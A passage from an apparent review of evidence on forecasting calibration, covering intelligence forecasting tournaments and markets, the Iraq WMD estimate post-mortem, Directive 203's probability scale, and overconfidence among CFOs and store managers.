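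The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that the superforecasters fell back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if luck had produced their first-year results. But the project had also given them unusually able teammates, which could have hidden some of the decline. They also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in the ordinary teams. The experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from talent, teammates or effort.

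*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later paper in the same journal, re-examines the findings on teams and training and raises the problem of uncontrolled differences in method. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and how often to revise their answers. Mellers and her colleagues compared scores within each question and found that training and teamwork still helped after they accounted for the timing and number of forecasts. Forecasters may also have differed in habits that the researchers did not measure.

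To produce a single forecast for each question, the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records. It then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. This makes sense for a crowd because if several people each have a separate reason to think an event is 70% likely, someone who knew all their reasons would be more than 70% sure. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), these methods together beat the simple average of the crowd.

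### Three years of calibration

The volunteers were only slightly overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore and colleagues examined three years of the tournament, covering thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 3% overall and by 1% among people who had both training and a team. As news came in, the forecasters became more accurate and more confident at about the same rate.

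The national security officials in Friedman's survey did far worse. The volunteers chose their questions, had months to revise their answers, and received scores, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Mellers and colleagues emphasize the feedback, noting that expert bridge players, racetrack bettors, and weather forecasters get it quickly and are well calibrated. This explanation is plausible, but the project gave everyone feedback, so it had no comparison group without it.

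Most of the remaining overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Mellers and her colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a failure to update, which doesn't explain why the early forecasts were overconfident before there was any news to update on.

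Training also improved discrimination, so the volunteers learned more than general caution. The benefit of a 45-minute module lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months.

### The classified market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 to people with access to the agencies' classified network. Google and Ford have also run internal markets, but traders on this one forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. If a contract pays 100 points when the test happens and trades at 60, the price implies a chance of about 60%. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, cite an estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts.

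Comparing the market's accuracy with that of ordinary analysis required probabilities, but the analysis reports contained only words. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, turned passages from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, into 99 questions for the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability that each one implied. Most questions had two or three readers. The readers also gave their own forecasts before reading each report and revised them afterwards.

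On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome, and the probabilities that readers took from the reports were 0.416 away. The market had an unfair advantage, because its questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out and traders could use the news in between. Stastny and Lehner tested whether this explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have been largest after the longest delays, but it was smallest then. They also asked the readers what each report implied in light of current events, and their average error fell only to 0.394.

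Neither source was well calibrated. The table shows how many events happened in each band of probability.

| Stated probability | Reports, as readers understood them | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, far fewer than either the reports or the market forecast. The market's six near-certain forecasts were all correct, but only 27% of the events it rated about 70% likely happened. Answering 18% to every question would have given a Brier score of 0.149, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. If each forecast in the table counts as the midpoint of its band, the market scores 0.143 and the reports score 0.223, so the market did better than the reports but hardly better than the constant answer. Stastny and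 Lehner had no obvious explanation for the poor calibration but suspected that the questions were unusually hard. Intelligence reports also tend to discuss dangers, many of which never materialize.

### Whose forecasts did the readers report?

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and objected that the study had not really measured the reports' accuracy. The readers were asked what the reports implied just after writing down their own forecasts, and he doubted that anyone could set aside such a recent judgment. Their own forecasts correlated with their readings of the reports at 0.52. Stastny and Lehner had noticed some influence of this kind but considered it small.

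Mandel also calculated Brier scores, counting each question once for every reader.

| Source of forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.252 |

Five people working alone had therefore matched a market with thousands of participants. They may have beaten it after reading the reports, though that difference could be due to chance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market won through the wisdom of crowds. The readers' own accuracy varied widely, so the reports might have looked better or worse with five different readers.

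The correlation is less damaging than Mandel suggests. A well-informed reader and a well-informed report should agree fairly often, because both draw on the same facts. Officials also have to work out what a report implies, much as the five readers did. For 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities that readers inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Some of the error that Stastny and Lehner attribute to the reports may have come from the readers, but reports that experienced analysts interpret so differently are a poor way to communicate probabilities.

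The reports did contain useful information. In 37 cases, a reader finished a report and moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from its conclusion, and 32 of those new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones. These readers apparently learned from the analysis even though they rejected the prediction. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and written reports to explain why.

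Mandel proposes a cleaner trial, in which an agency would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Even that would not show why one group did better, because market traders choose their questions, decide when to forecast, get regular feedback, and are volunteers who presumably like forecasting.

### Why so few reports used the forecasts

No agency took over the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not part of a research agency's job, and the funding expired in 2020. One person who knew the market estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. The ACE methods had even less effect on reports. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module,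 but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from the project's polls into a finished report.

Samotin and her colleagues spoke to 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022, all of whom knew about the market or ACE. Fifteen (60%) mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 (56%) decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 (48%) ignorance or doubt about the tools' accuracy. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods.

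The order of the top three obstacles means little, since only one or two people separate each from the next. The interviewers also inferred the obstacles from people's suggestions for making new forecasting programs permanent. They found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own research, so analysts who disliked the market were probably underrepresented. One of the three researchers, Michael Horowitz, had worked on research from the Good Judgment Project.

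The interviews give more detail on how these obstacles worked. No office had the job of bringing new methods to all the agencies, and as one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Analysts had little to gain from citing the market and possibly something to lose. The market gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior analyst's. It also produced numbers that people could later check, and one interviewee thought middle managers would worry about a record of their mistakes.

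Some interviewees thought the probabilities had little bearing on policy. One said that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true of many decisions, but a government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy ought to care about the difference. A stronger complaint is that officials wanted to know the reasoning behind a number, and neither the market nor ACE routinely summarized it.

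One analyst said he had no idea that the market was valuable and had assumed its users were "people who were bored." This was partly understandable, because Stastny and Lehner's comparison appeared only two years before the market's funding ended, and Mandel disputed it a year later. If an agency had run the cleaner trial in the market's early years, analysts could have had better evidence for deciding whether to pay attention to it.

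The market completed most of the feedback loop, but the people who wrote and read intelligence reports did not have to change anything in response. Many interviewees thought a request from a senior official to see the crowd's forecast would solve the problem, because analysts would then have a reason to include the forecast. Fifteen of the 25 supported requiring reports to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected analysts to treat such a requirement as a formality.

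### Successors in Washington and London

A public forecasting program continued outside the agencies. In 2022, INFER replaced Foretell, which a research center at Georgetown University had run. The University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs. According to RAND (2024), the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy provided the initial funding, and the organizers hoped to add classified sites later. In February 2024 the program moved to RAND, a policy research organization that does much of its work for the US government, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

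RAND tried to connect the forecasts to work already under way. Its review of the program's first year there describes questions written for RAND researchers on Russian propaganda in Germany and on China's ability to make advanced chipmaking equipment, and a set on security hotspots for a government client (RAND, 2024). The researchers and the client gave the forecasts an audience, which the classified market had lacked, though the review doesn't identify any decision the forecasts changed. RAND also picked out 50 of the best forecasters, who consistently beat the rest of the crowd.

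In December 2024 RAND was planning to expand the program in 2025. By December 2026 it had shut the platform and left a read-only archive, which contains neither a date nor a reason for the closure. Over seven seasons, including those before the move, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts, and the program scored 298 of its 409 questions.

RAND researchers have continued to study the subject. *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (RAND, 2026) compares crowd forecasts about Chinese chipmaking equipment with those of an expert workshop. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly, but one topic isn't enough to show whether experts or crowds are better in general. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) present forecasting as an addition to techniques analysts already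 use, such as scenario planning. That approach might meet less resistance than a market that seems to compete with analysts.

In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which oversees standards for British intelligence analysis, runs a similar forecasting platform inside the government, called Cosmic Bazaar. In February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). Having an office in charge removes one of the obstacles the American interviewees described. But participation figures don't show whether ministers or analysts use the results, and the American market had more than twice as many forecasters.

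### Questions that are easy to settle

One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that supporters of forecasting platforms spent too much effort on "asking things that can be measured." In his view, they were making intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful." A tournament needs questions that a judge can settle by a fixed date, but an official may want to know whether a country is becoming unstable, a question with no obvious deadline or test.

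Stastny and Lehner use an invented example, modelled on real reports, to show how a forecast's meaning can change when it is turned into a market question. In the example, analysts warn of "widespread internal violence" in a country. The market question is whether fighting between two particular groups will kill at least 100 people in a week, with at least ten deaths on each side. A country could suffer a great deal of violence without meeting that definition.

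A precise question can also come true in a way that nobody had in mind. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and this counted as a yes on the question of whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters had started near 20% and lowered their estimates over time. Its trained teams had a Brier score of 0.72 on the usual scale, worse than untrained people working alone. Yet an official worried about a naval battle would have been right to feel reassured by their forecasts.

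This objection is sound, but it applies less widely than it may seem. Stastny and Lehner kept the reports' own loose wording in 28 of their 99 questions, such as whether one group would "seek to confront" another's militia. The market's administrators settled all 28, though they had to use their discretion, and other judges might have settled some differently. The market's lead over the reports was about as large on these questions as on the precise ones. An agency can also replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Interviewees suggested taking questions from the National Security Council's requests and letting analysts write some questions themselves.

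Cost used to limit how many questions an agency could ask, and AI is removing that limit. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the AI team in the Metaculus contests fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to almost nothing in summer 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and contrasts them with teams of superforecasters that cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chances of another, among those still to be tested. Officials need these forecasts to choose between policies. To decide on sanctions, for example, they need the chance of a war with sanctions and the chance without them, but only the forecast for the option they choose can be scored.

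## The post-mortem after the Iraq weapons estimate

American intelligence agencies put far more effort into explaining their worst failures than into scoring their forecasts. The best-known explanation is the post-mortem (a review of what went wrong) on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which the agencies jointly told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. The presidential WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It explained in detail how this happened, but it could not show whether the agencies were generally overconfident, because nobody had scored their other judgments.

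### What the agencies wrote

The estimate was 90 pages long. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) rank some of its conclusions by confidence. The last column of the table gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, as summarized in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*.

| Judgment | Confidence | What the searchers found |
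|---|---|---|
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons | High | No biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed UN limits | High | Correct |
| Iraq is continuing its weapons programs and expanding some of them | High | No attempt to revive the nuclear program after 1991, no credible sign of new chemical production |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No weapon; uranium enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991 |
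| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda | Low | Impossible to test |

The agencies did not explain what these confidence levels meant, as the National Intelligence University notes. Elsewhere in the estimate they used ordinary probability words, saying the chances were even that smallpox was part of Iraq's program. A reader could not tell whether "high confidence" meant 80% or 99%, or whether it described the quality of the evidence.

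Some agencies dissented on the nuclear program. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets and saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The Department of Energy also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but thought other evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. As the commission points out, readers couldn't tell from the phrase "most agencies" that the CIA and the Department of Energy had incompatible reasons for agreeing. None of the dissents printed with the key judgments disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

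The public saw a firmer version of the estimate than the classified text, which begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the CIA released the same month, omits the words "We judge that."

### What the commission found

The commission found it reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had weapons, since it had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear program and obstructed inspectors. But it criticized them for letting that hypothesis become a presumption, so that they wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to the opposite conclusion.

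Analysts then explained away the evidence against their view. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. The agencies' rocket experts thought the tubes' specifications were too precise for rockets, but they did not know the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of comparable American ones. Satellite photography of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and analysts who did not know this saw more activity in the pictures and thought Iraq had become more active.

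Nearly all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical program. Curveball's story changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The errors about chemical and biological weapons were therefore not independent.

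The commission called a related problem "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another and forget that the earlier one was uncertain. Suppose they see a 70% chance that trucks at a depot are carrying chemical shells and, if they are, an 80% chance that Iraq has recently enlarged its stockpile. The photographs then justify only 56% confidence that the stockpile grew, but an analyst who forgets the doubt about the trucks will report 80%. The actual estimate's claim that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the past year rested largely on such photographs. A later review found that the trucks were probably doing routine maintenance and supply work.

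The estimate contained caveats, but they were badly placed. The admission that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than before the 1991 Gulf War appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was reviving the program. Analysts also told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons, but they had not told their readers this.

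The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had interpreted the shift from earlier assessments as a sign, though not proof, of undue influence by policymakers. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* objected that the commission ignored whether President Bush and his aides had misrepresented the intelligence they received. That question is separate from whether analysts were overconfident, but it affects how much one can blame the analysts for the public's false certainty.

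### Directive 203

In 2004, before the WMD Commission reported, Congress passed a law requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned that requirement into rules for analysts in 2007. The commission made 74 recommendations. In its *Analysis*, it asked for routine examination of finished reports, training that used lessons from post-mortems, and a common meaning for phrases such as "with a high degree of certainty".

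The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, revised the directive, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The directive requires analysts to follow nine standards. They should describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should say what follows if the assumption is wrong. They must also choose their probability words from a fixed scale.

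| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because confidence refers to how well supported a judgment is and probability refers to how likely the event is. An analyst with strong evidence that a coin is fair could have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The 2002 estimate would have been clearer under this rule, though "likely" still covers any probability from 55% to 80%.

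It is unclear how often analysts use the scale. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief finds it restrictive and says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, defined in the article as less than 30% of the time, a range that doesn't match any of the directive's own bands.

Accuracy is one of the nine standards, and analysts should write their judgments clearly enough for someone to check them later. But agencies do not have to count how often those judgments come true, and their reviewers usually skip the accuracy standard.

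### What one failure cannot show

The commission had good evidence that the Iraq estimate was overconfident, since analysts could have discovered many of its weaknesses at the time. But one failed estimate can't show whether an agency is overconfident in general. Suppose an agency makes 200 judgments with 90% confidence. About 20 will be wrong if it is well calibrated, and 60 if it is badly overconfident and only 70% come true. In either case, a commission that investigates the most damaging failure will meet analysts who were very sure and wrong. To tell the difference, it would have to count the judgments that proved right, which would be about 180 in the first case and 140 in the second.

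The same problem affects the search for causes. Even if analysts relied on a single source in most of their failures, that doesn't show that single sources were the cause. Secrets are hard to obtain, so analysts may have relied on single sources just as often when they were right. Some faults are clear without studying successful estimates. In 2002, for example, agencies used reports from a source they had already identified as a fabricator.

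Besides Iraq, the commission published case studies on Libya, Afghanistan and terrorism, and it credited the agencies with some successes. But a few important cases aren't enough to calculate a success rate. Reviewers who know the outcome also have to resist hindsight bias, which the commission acknowledged as an occupational hazard.

In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) imagine a policymaker who asks why he should trust the agencies' next estimate when the last one misled him. After a post-mortem, the agencies can only promise not to repeat the mistake. If they had scored many judgments, they could tell him how often events they call almost certain happen. The Canadian unit could have answered him because it scored its forecasts continuously, not only after something had gone wrong.

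### Correcting for the last mistake

An agency's promise not to repeat a mistake can lead it to make the opposite one. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers argued in a 2011 article that intelligence agencies are caught in "accountability ping-pong". Analysts become quicker to warn after critics blame their agency for missing a threat, then slower again after critics blame it for a false alarm. They may get no better at distinguishing real threats from imaginary ones.

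Suppose 20 of 100 countries have secret weapons programs, and an agency detects 14 of them while wrongly accusing 16 of the other 80 countries. After a scandal over a program it missed, the agency accepts weaker evidence. With the same skill, it might now detect 18 programs but wrongly accuse about 37 countries. A post-mortem on the missed program would seem to have worked until one of the false accusations had consequences.

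In November 1990 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much larger program than they had thought, and the commission found that this surprise strongly influenced their later assessments. The 2002 key judgments cited what the war had revealed as a reason to think the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts. Analysts were right to take Iraqi deception more seriously after 1991, but they went wrong when they began to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful deception, because no inspection could then have reassured them.

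One pair of errors can't establish that blame usually causes overcorrection. Forecast scores from before and after many post-mortems would be much better evidence, but the agencies did not keep them.

### Scoring 199 judgments about nuclear weapons

Outsiders can sometimes do the scoring from declassified documents. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He found 199 testable judgments and another 54 that were too vague to test. He counted a judgment as correct if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. On this measure, 49% of the judgments from 1957 and 1958 were correct, compared with 87% from 1960 to 1966.

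Miller's online appendix also gives the probabilities, which he inferred from the analysts' wording. The table shows how many judgments came true at the probability levels analysts used most.

| Probability | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

The early analysts were extremely overconfident, mostly in expecting too many countries to seek nuclear weapons. They wrongly attributed that intention at least twice to each of seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan. Their judgments have a Brier score of 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The later judgments score about 0.12.

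Miller concludes that analysts learned from their early failures. He tested several other explanations. Spy satellites began flying in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than the ones on which analysts improved. Vague judgments did not become more common, so analysts were not simply avoiding difficult calls. In 1961, a committee's post-mortem on the agencies' failure to detect Israel's nuclear program in time recommended much more work on the spread of nuclear weapons, but this can't explain the improvement because accuracy had already risen by 1960.

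How the analysts learned is less clear. Their forecasts normally covered ten years, so in 1960 nobody could know whether most of the forecasts from 1957 and 1958 were right. But the analysts could have noticed that they had misjudged some countries' current intentions. In 1960 the CIA also wrote a "validity study" of its 1958 estimate. If that study covered the whole estimate, including the correct judgments, it was closer to scoring than to a post-mortem. The evidence is also weaker than the number 199 makes it look, because the judgments came from only seven years' estimates and often concerned the same countries. But the improvement seems to have lasted. Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974 and found 89% of its judgments correct.

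### MITRE's method for written reports

Lehner and colleagues scored reports that contain no numbers by asking readers what probability the wording implied, a method similar to the one Stastny and Lehner later used. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged what happened. In one case, intelligence analysts had written that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five readers took this to mean a 70% to 85% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver. One expert judged that they definitely had been, and another could not decide what "major driver" meant.

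The researchers applied the method to ten documents. Eight came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's, and two were declassified key judgments from National Intelligence Estimates on Iraq's stability and on terrorism. The experts could determine whether 144 forecasts had come true. Of the 34 that readers interpreted as 80% likely, 28 came true, while only 7 of the 15 at 60% did. At six of the seven probability levels with enough forecasts to examine, events happened less often than the wording implied, so the documents were slightly overconfident.

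Lehner and his colleagues had expected much worse results. They suspected that analysts remember a "may occur" forecast as meaning "probably" if the event happens and "probably not" if it doesn't, and so develop an illusion of accuracy. They acknowledged that their results did not support this. The two government estimates looked about as good as the commercial reports, but two documents are too few to show whether the reforms after Iraq had worked. The method may also understate overconfidence. If one reader takes a phrase to mean 95% and another 65%, their average of 80% is more cautious than the first reader's interpretation.

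### Should agencies judge the reasoning or the result?

Many analysts told Lehner and his colleagues that they wanted to be judged on their reasoning rather than their results. They argued that good analysis can lead to a wrong forecast and bad analysis to a right one, so reviewers should ask whether analysts used sound methods and drew sensible conclusions from the facts they had. Some added that officials need understanding and options more than predictions. These points are sensible when applied to a single report. An analyst who gave Iraq a 70% chance of having chemical weapons in 2002, and explained how thin the evidence was, might have done her job well.

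Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply that luck evens out over many judgments, as it does over many hands of poker. They argue that agencies need to know how good their analysts' judgment is precisely because, as some scholars object, every intelligence question is unique. If questions repeated, agencies could simply look up how often the event had happened before. They accept that some questions are harder than others. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25, while someone who correctly gives the top card of a shuffled deck a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace can expect about 0.07. An agency should therefore compare analysts only with others who work on similar problems.

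Friedman and Zeckhauser also dispute how much work scoring would take. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, wrote in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. They calculate that four people could keep up by each checking one judgment a day. With weekends and holidays off, it would take at least five people, still a tiny staff for an intelligence service.

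Their most important reply is that the case for judging methods depends on an untested assumption. Directive 203 can improve accuracy only if analysts who follow its standards make better judgments, and Tetlock and Mellers called this a "massive institutional bet". Lehner and colleagues give examples of professions in which similar assumptions proved wrong. Experienced police interrogators, for instance, are confident that they can spot liars but do no better than untrained students. An agency that scored its judgments could find out which methods help. It could also protect a good analyst who was wrong about something important, because her managers could look at the rest of her record.

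Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts enter the main judgments of each report they submit in a database, each with a probability that readers need not see. When an outcome is due, the system would prompt someone to record it. Agencies could also rate each judgment's importance in advance and score the most important ones separately, since analysts might do well on hundreds of routine questions and badly on the few that could lead to a war.

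## Executives and managers who receive regular feedback

Unlike intelligence analysts, who seldom learn how often their forecasts come true, business executives can usually check theirs against regular reports of sales, profits and share prices. Many remain overconfident anyway. American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the stock market's return, but the actual return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time. Managers at a chain of food stores predicted better rankings than their records justified, even after years of quarterly results.

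### Ten years of stock-market forecasts

In a quarterly survey, Duke University asks the chief financial officers (CFOs) of American companies to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The CFOs give a best guess, a low figure they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range.

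Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, compared 13,346 of these ranges, from 40 surveys between June 2001 and March 2011, with actual market returns. The return fell within the range 36% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006. The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. The middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of about 42 points. Fewer than 4% of the CFOs gave a range that wide.

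Of the actual returns, 31% fell below the CFOs' ranges and 33% fell above them, so the CFOs' main problem was overconfidence rather than optimism. Their best guesses also had no detectable relationship to the actual returns.

The sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because everyone in a survey was forecasting the same number and each one-year forecast overlapped with the next three. Ten years contain only about ten separate annual returns, and these included the crash of 2008. Ben-David and his colleagues allowed for the overlap and put the standard error of the coverage figure, a measure of how far chance might move it, at about 8 points. The shortfall was 44 points, so chance is a poor explanation. A Japanese study of chief executives also found coverage of 36%.

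Trouble with numbers does not appear to explain the CFOs' overconfidence. When the researchers asked them how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year, more than half came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those who were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges for the market. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey usually responded, but the researchers found no sign that overconfident CFOs were more likely to take part.

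CFOs who gave narrow ranges when forecasting the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest more and borrow more. The study can't show that overconfidence caused the extra investment.

### What CFOs do after a miss

In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues followed CFOs who answered the survey repeatedly. They had 4,643 cases with a forecast, the actual return, and the same CFO's new forecast a year later. CFOs whose range had missed the actual return widened their next range by an average of 2 percentage points, from about 12. At that rate, a CFO would need 14 misses to reach a realistic width of 40 points.

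Most CFOs would never widen their ranges enough, because they adjusted less with practice. Those who missed on their first response widened their ranges by about 3 points, but by the ninth response they hardly changed them. CFOs who started with the narrowest ranges, under 10 points, added only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who started above 20 points added more than 7. In the surveys from late 2011 to 2017, the share of outcomes that fell within their ranges dropped to 24%.

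Even the 2 points may overstate how much the CFOs learned. A CFO who happens to give an unusually narrow range one year is more likely to miss, and she will probably give a more typical range the next year whether or not she noticed the miss. Unusually wide ranges should likewise tend to be followed by narrower ones, and CFOs who had hit did narrow their next range by more than 5 points.

Boutros and colleagues explain the small adjustments with a model in which CFOs follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an existing belief with new evidence. Suppose a CFO thinks that annual returns have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 5.5 points, and is as sure of this as if she had n years of data. The market then lands 17 points from her forecast. In a simple version of the model, her new estimate of the standard deviation, s, is:

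s² = (n × 5.5² + 17²) / (n + 1)

If n is 5, s rises to 8.6 and her 80% range widens from about 15 points to 23. If n is 50, s rises only to 5.9 and her range widens by about one point. In the second case she has responded correctly to the miss, but she had no good reason to be so sure beforehand, because decades of freely available returns had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The model explains why this initial mistake lasts, but not why she made it.

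The CFOs' feedback was also weaker than it looks. Anyone can look up the market's return, but a CFO who has forgotten the range she forecast can't tell whether the return fell inside it. And she gets only one new annual return a year.

Feedback may even increase overconfidence. Carrier Management's *Is Expertise a Liability?* (2022) reports on a Rutgers study in which experts, including financial strategists, were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after learning that they had been wrong. The CFOs in the Duke survey, by contrast, became less overconfident after feedback.

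### Store managers who remember better results

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who each run one store in a food and drink chain and whose feedback is much harder to miss. Every quarter, the company ranks them on profit, sales growth, an undercover customer's rating and a regional manager's assessment. The median bonus is 22% of base salary for the quarter, with a median of 36% in the top fifth of the ranking and 13% in the bottom fifth. Every manager receives a table of the full ranking and discusses it with a senior manager.

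In late 2015 the researchers attended the managers' regular meetings and questioned 239 of them. The managers sat behind dividers, could not use their phones, and knew that the company would never see their answers. They predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in for that quarter and earned about $22 if they were right. They also tried to recall their exact rank in the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, and earned $1.50 if they came within ten places.

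| Comparison | Too favorable | About right | Too unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and actual result | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| Prediction and forecast from past results | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Remembered rank and actual rank | 56% | 20% | 24% |

The second row is the fairer test of the predictions, because a manager who predicts sensibly can still have an unlucky quarter. It compares each prediction with the quintile the manager was most likely to finish in, which the researchers calculated from her previous eight results. Only 77 managers had long enough records, and on average they predicted a finish about half a quintile too high. Managers with more than two years of results were no more realistic than newer ones.

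This is closer to an optimism bias, though Huffman and colleagues call it overconfidence. The managers predicted which fifth they would most likely finish in but didn't say how sure they were, so the study can't test their calibration.

Managers' memories were further off, and in a chain of about 300 stores they remembered their rank as, on average, more than 30 places better than it was. Those who had finished near the top remembered accurately, which suggests that the others could have too. Managers near the bottom could hardly remember a rank worse than their real one, which could have skewed the average, but the result was similar when the researchers left out the lowest fifth.

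Managers who remembered their past performance as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to predict a better result than their record justified, after allowing for their actual rank. The first error could lead to the second. Of managers who finished a quarter in the middle fifth, 13% finished the next one in the top fifth, compared with 43% of those who had finished in the top fifth, so a middling manager who remembers a top finish will expect another. But the estimate comes from only 75 managers, and the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 40 points.

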